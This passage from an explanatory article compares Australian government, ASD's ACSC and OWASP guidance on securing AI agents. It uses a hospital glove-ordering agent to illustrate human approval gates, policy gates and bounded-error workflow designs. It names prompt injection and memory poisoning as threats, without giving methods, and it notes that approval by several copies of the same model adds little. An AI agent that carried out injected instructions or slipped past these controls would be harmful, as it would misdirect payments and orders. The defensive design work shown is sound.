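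*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that such a network is not a society, because its agents have no shared protocol, norms or way to settle disputes. Reid and colleagues expect failures in this tier to appear across whole populations of agents, and say that no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks. They describe these gaps for policymakers but don't recommend how to fill them.

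OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments require model developers, the firms that host models, the organisations that deploy them, and users to each secure the systems they control. This would fix many of the weaknesses that attackers use, including badly protected logins like those in the Hugging Face attack. But some failures happen even when every system is secure. In the carton mix-up, the hospital's and the supplier's systems each worked as their owners intended, and the fault was in how the two interacted.

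### The Australian guidance and the OWASP list

Three documents cover much of this topic. The report by Reid and colleagues for the Australian government focuses on who is in a position to act. The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners in four other countries covers what an organisation should do to secure its agents. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws in software, covers what can go wrong.

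| | Reid and colleagues | ASD's ACSC and partners | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Risks and controls, sorted by governance tier | Practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents | Ten categories of risk, including poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents and cascading failures |
| Most useful for | Deciding whether to connect agents to other organisations | Securing agents that one organisation controls | Checking that a threat assessment has no obvious gaps |
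| Advice on the glove order | Work out which controls need the supplier's cooperation | Don't let an agent make large payments without human approval | Treat the order file and the agents' memories as targets |

The three documents are mostly compatible, and ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend OWASP's work for identifying threats to plan for. Their own guidance is the most cautious of the three, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out a payments agent. Reid and colleagues leave the decision to each organisation once it has identified its tier and the controls it can apply there.

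ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but this adds little if the agents are copies of the same model. The agencies sensibly suggest also requiring human approval for the highest stakes.

### When a fixed workflow is enough

These controls make the system more complicated, and complexity is one of the two causes of the accidents Perrow describes. The controls can also interfere with one another. For example, if the hospital rolls back its order file, it may also erase the breaker's count of recent faults, and payments to a faulty supplier may resume. Each control also takes away some of the freedom that made agents attractive.

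Controls can preserve most of the time an agent saves if they run in ordinary software and call on people only for exceptions. If the purchasing agent saves a clerk six minutes on each of 20 orders a week, it saves two hours in total. Spending five minutes checking every order would use up 100 of those 120 minutes. If the clerk checks only the orders that a policy gate refuses, which were 11% of orders in Jing's test, checking takes about 11 minutes a week.

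A more radical option is to avoid using an agent, since many tasks don't need one. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. The glove order could be a fixed workflow that orders 400 boxes from the usual supplier at the listed price whenever the storeroom falls below 200, and pays the account on file. Attackers couldn't use prompt injection or memory poisoning against it. It would also be much easier to test, since the same stock level always produces the same order.

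The workflow would fail when something unusual happened, such as an outbreak or a supplier changing its packaging. An agent's flexibility is useful in these cases, so a sensible compromise is to let the agent adjust the workflow instead of replacing it. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys this arrangement in power grids, vehicles and other systems that must stay stable. A language model occasionally changes the goals, a safety filter checks its proposals, and a fast, conventional controller operates the system.

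In the hospital's version, the agent would set a target for the storeroom once a week, and ordinary software would order a quarter of the shortfall each day. An error in the target then has a limited effect on each order:

error in the day's order ≤ L × error in the target

Here L is 0.25. If the agent sets the target 400 boxes too high, the first day's order is 100 boxes too large and the second day's is 75 too large, so a clerk who notices after two days has 175 extra boxes instead of 400. If the agent doesn't answer, the software keeps the previous target.

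Du and Chan present this reasoning as a design template, not a theorem, and regard the widespread lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The formula helps only if the agent's error has a known limit. An agent that confused boxes with cartons might set a target of 4,000 instead of 400, and the first day's order would be 900 boxes too large. The hospital could have the software reject any target above 1,000. If an outbreak required 4,000 boxes, a clerk would have to raise that limit by hand.
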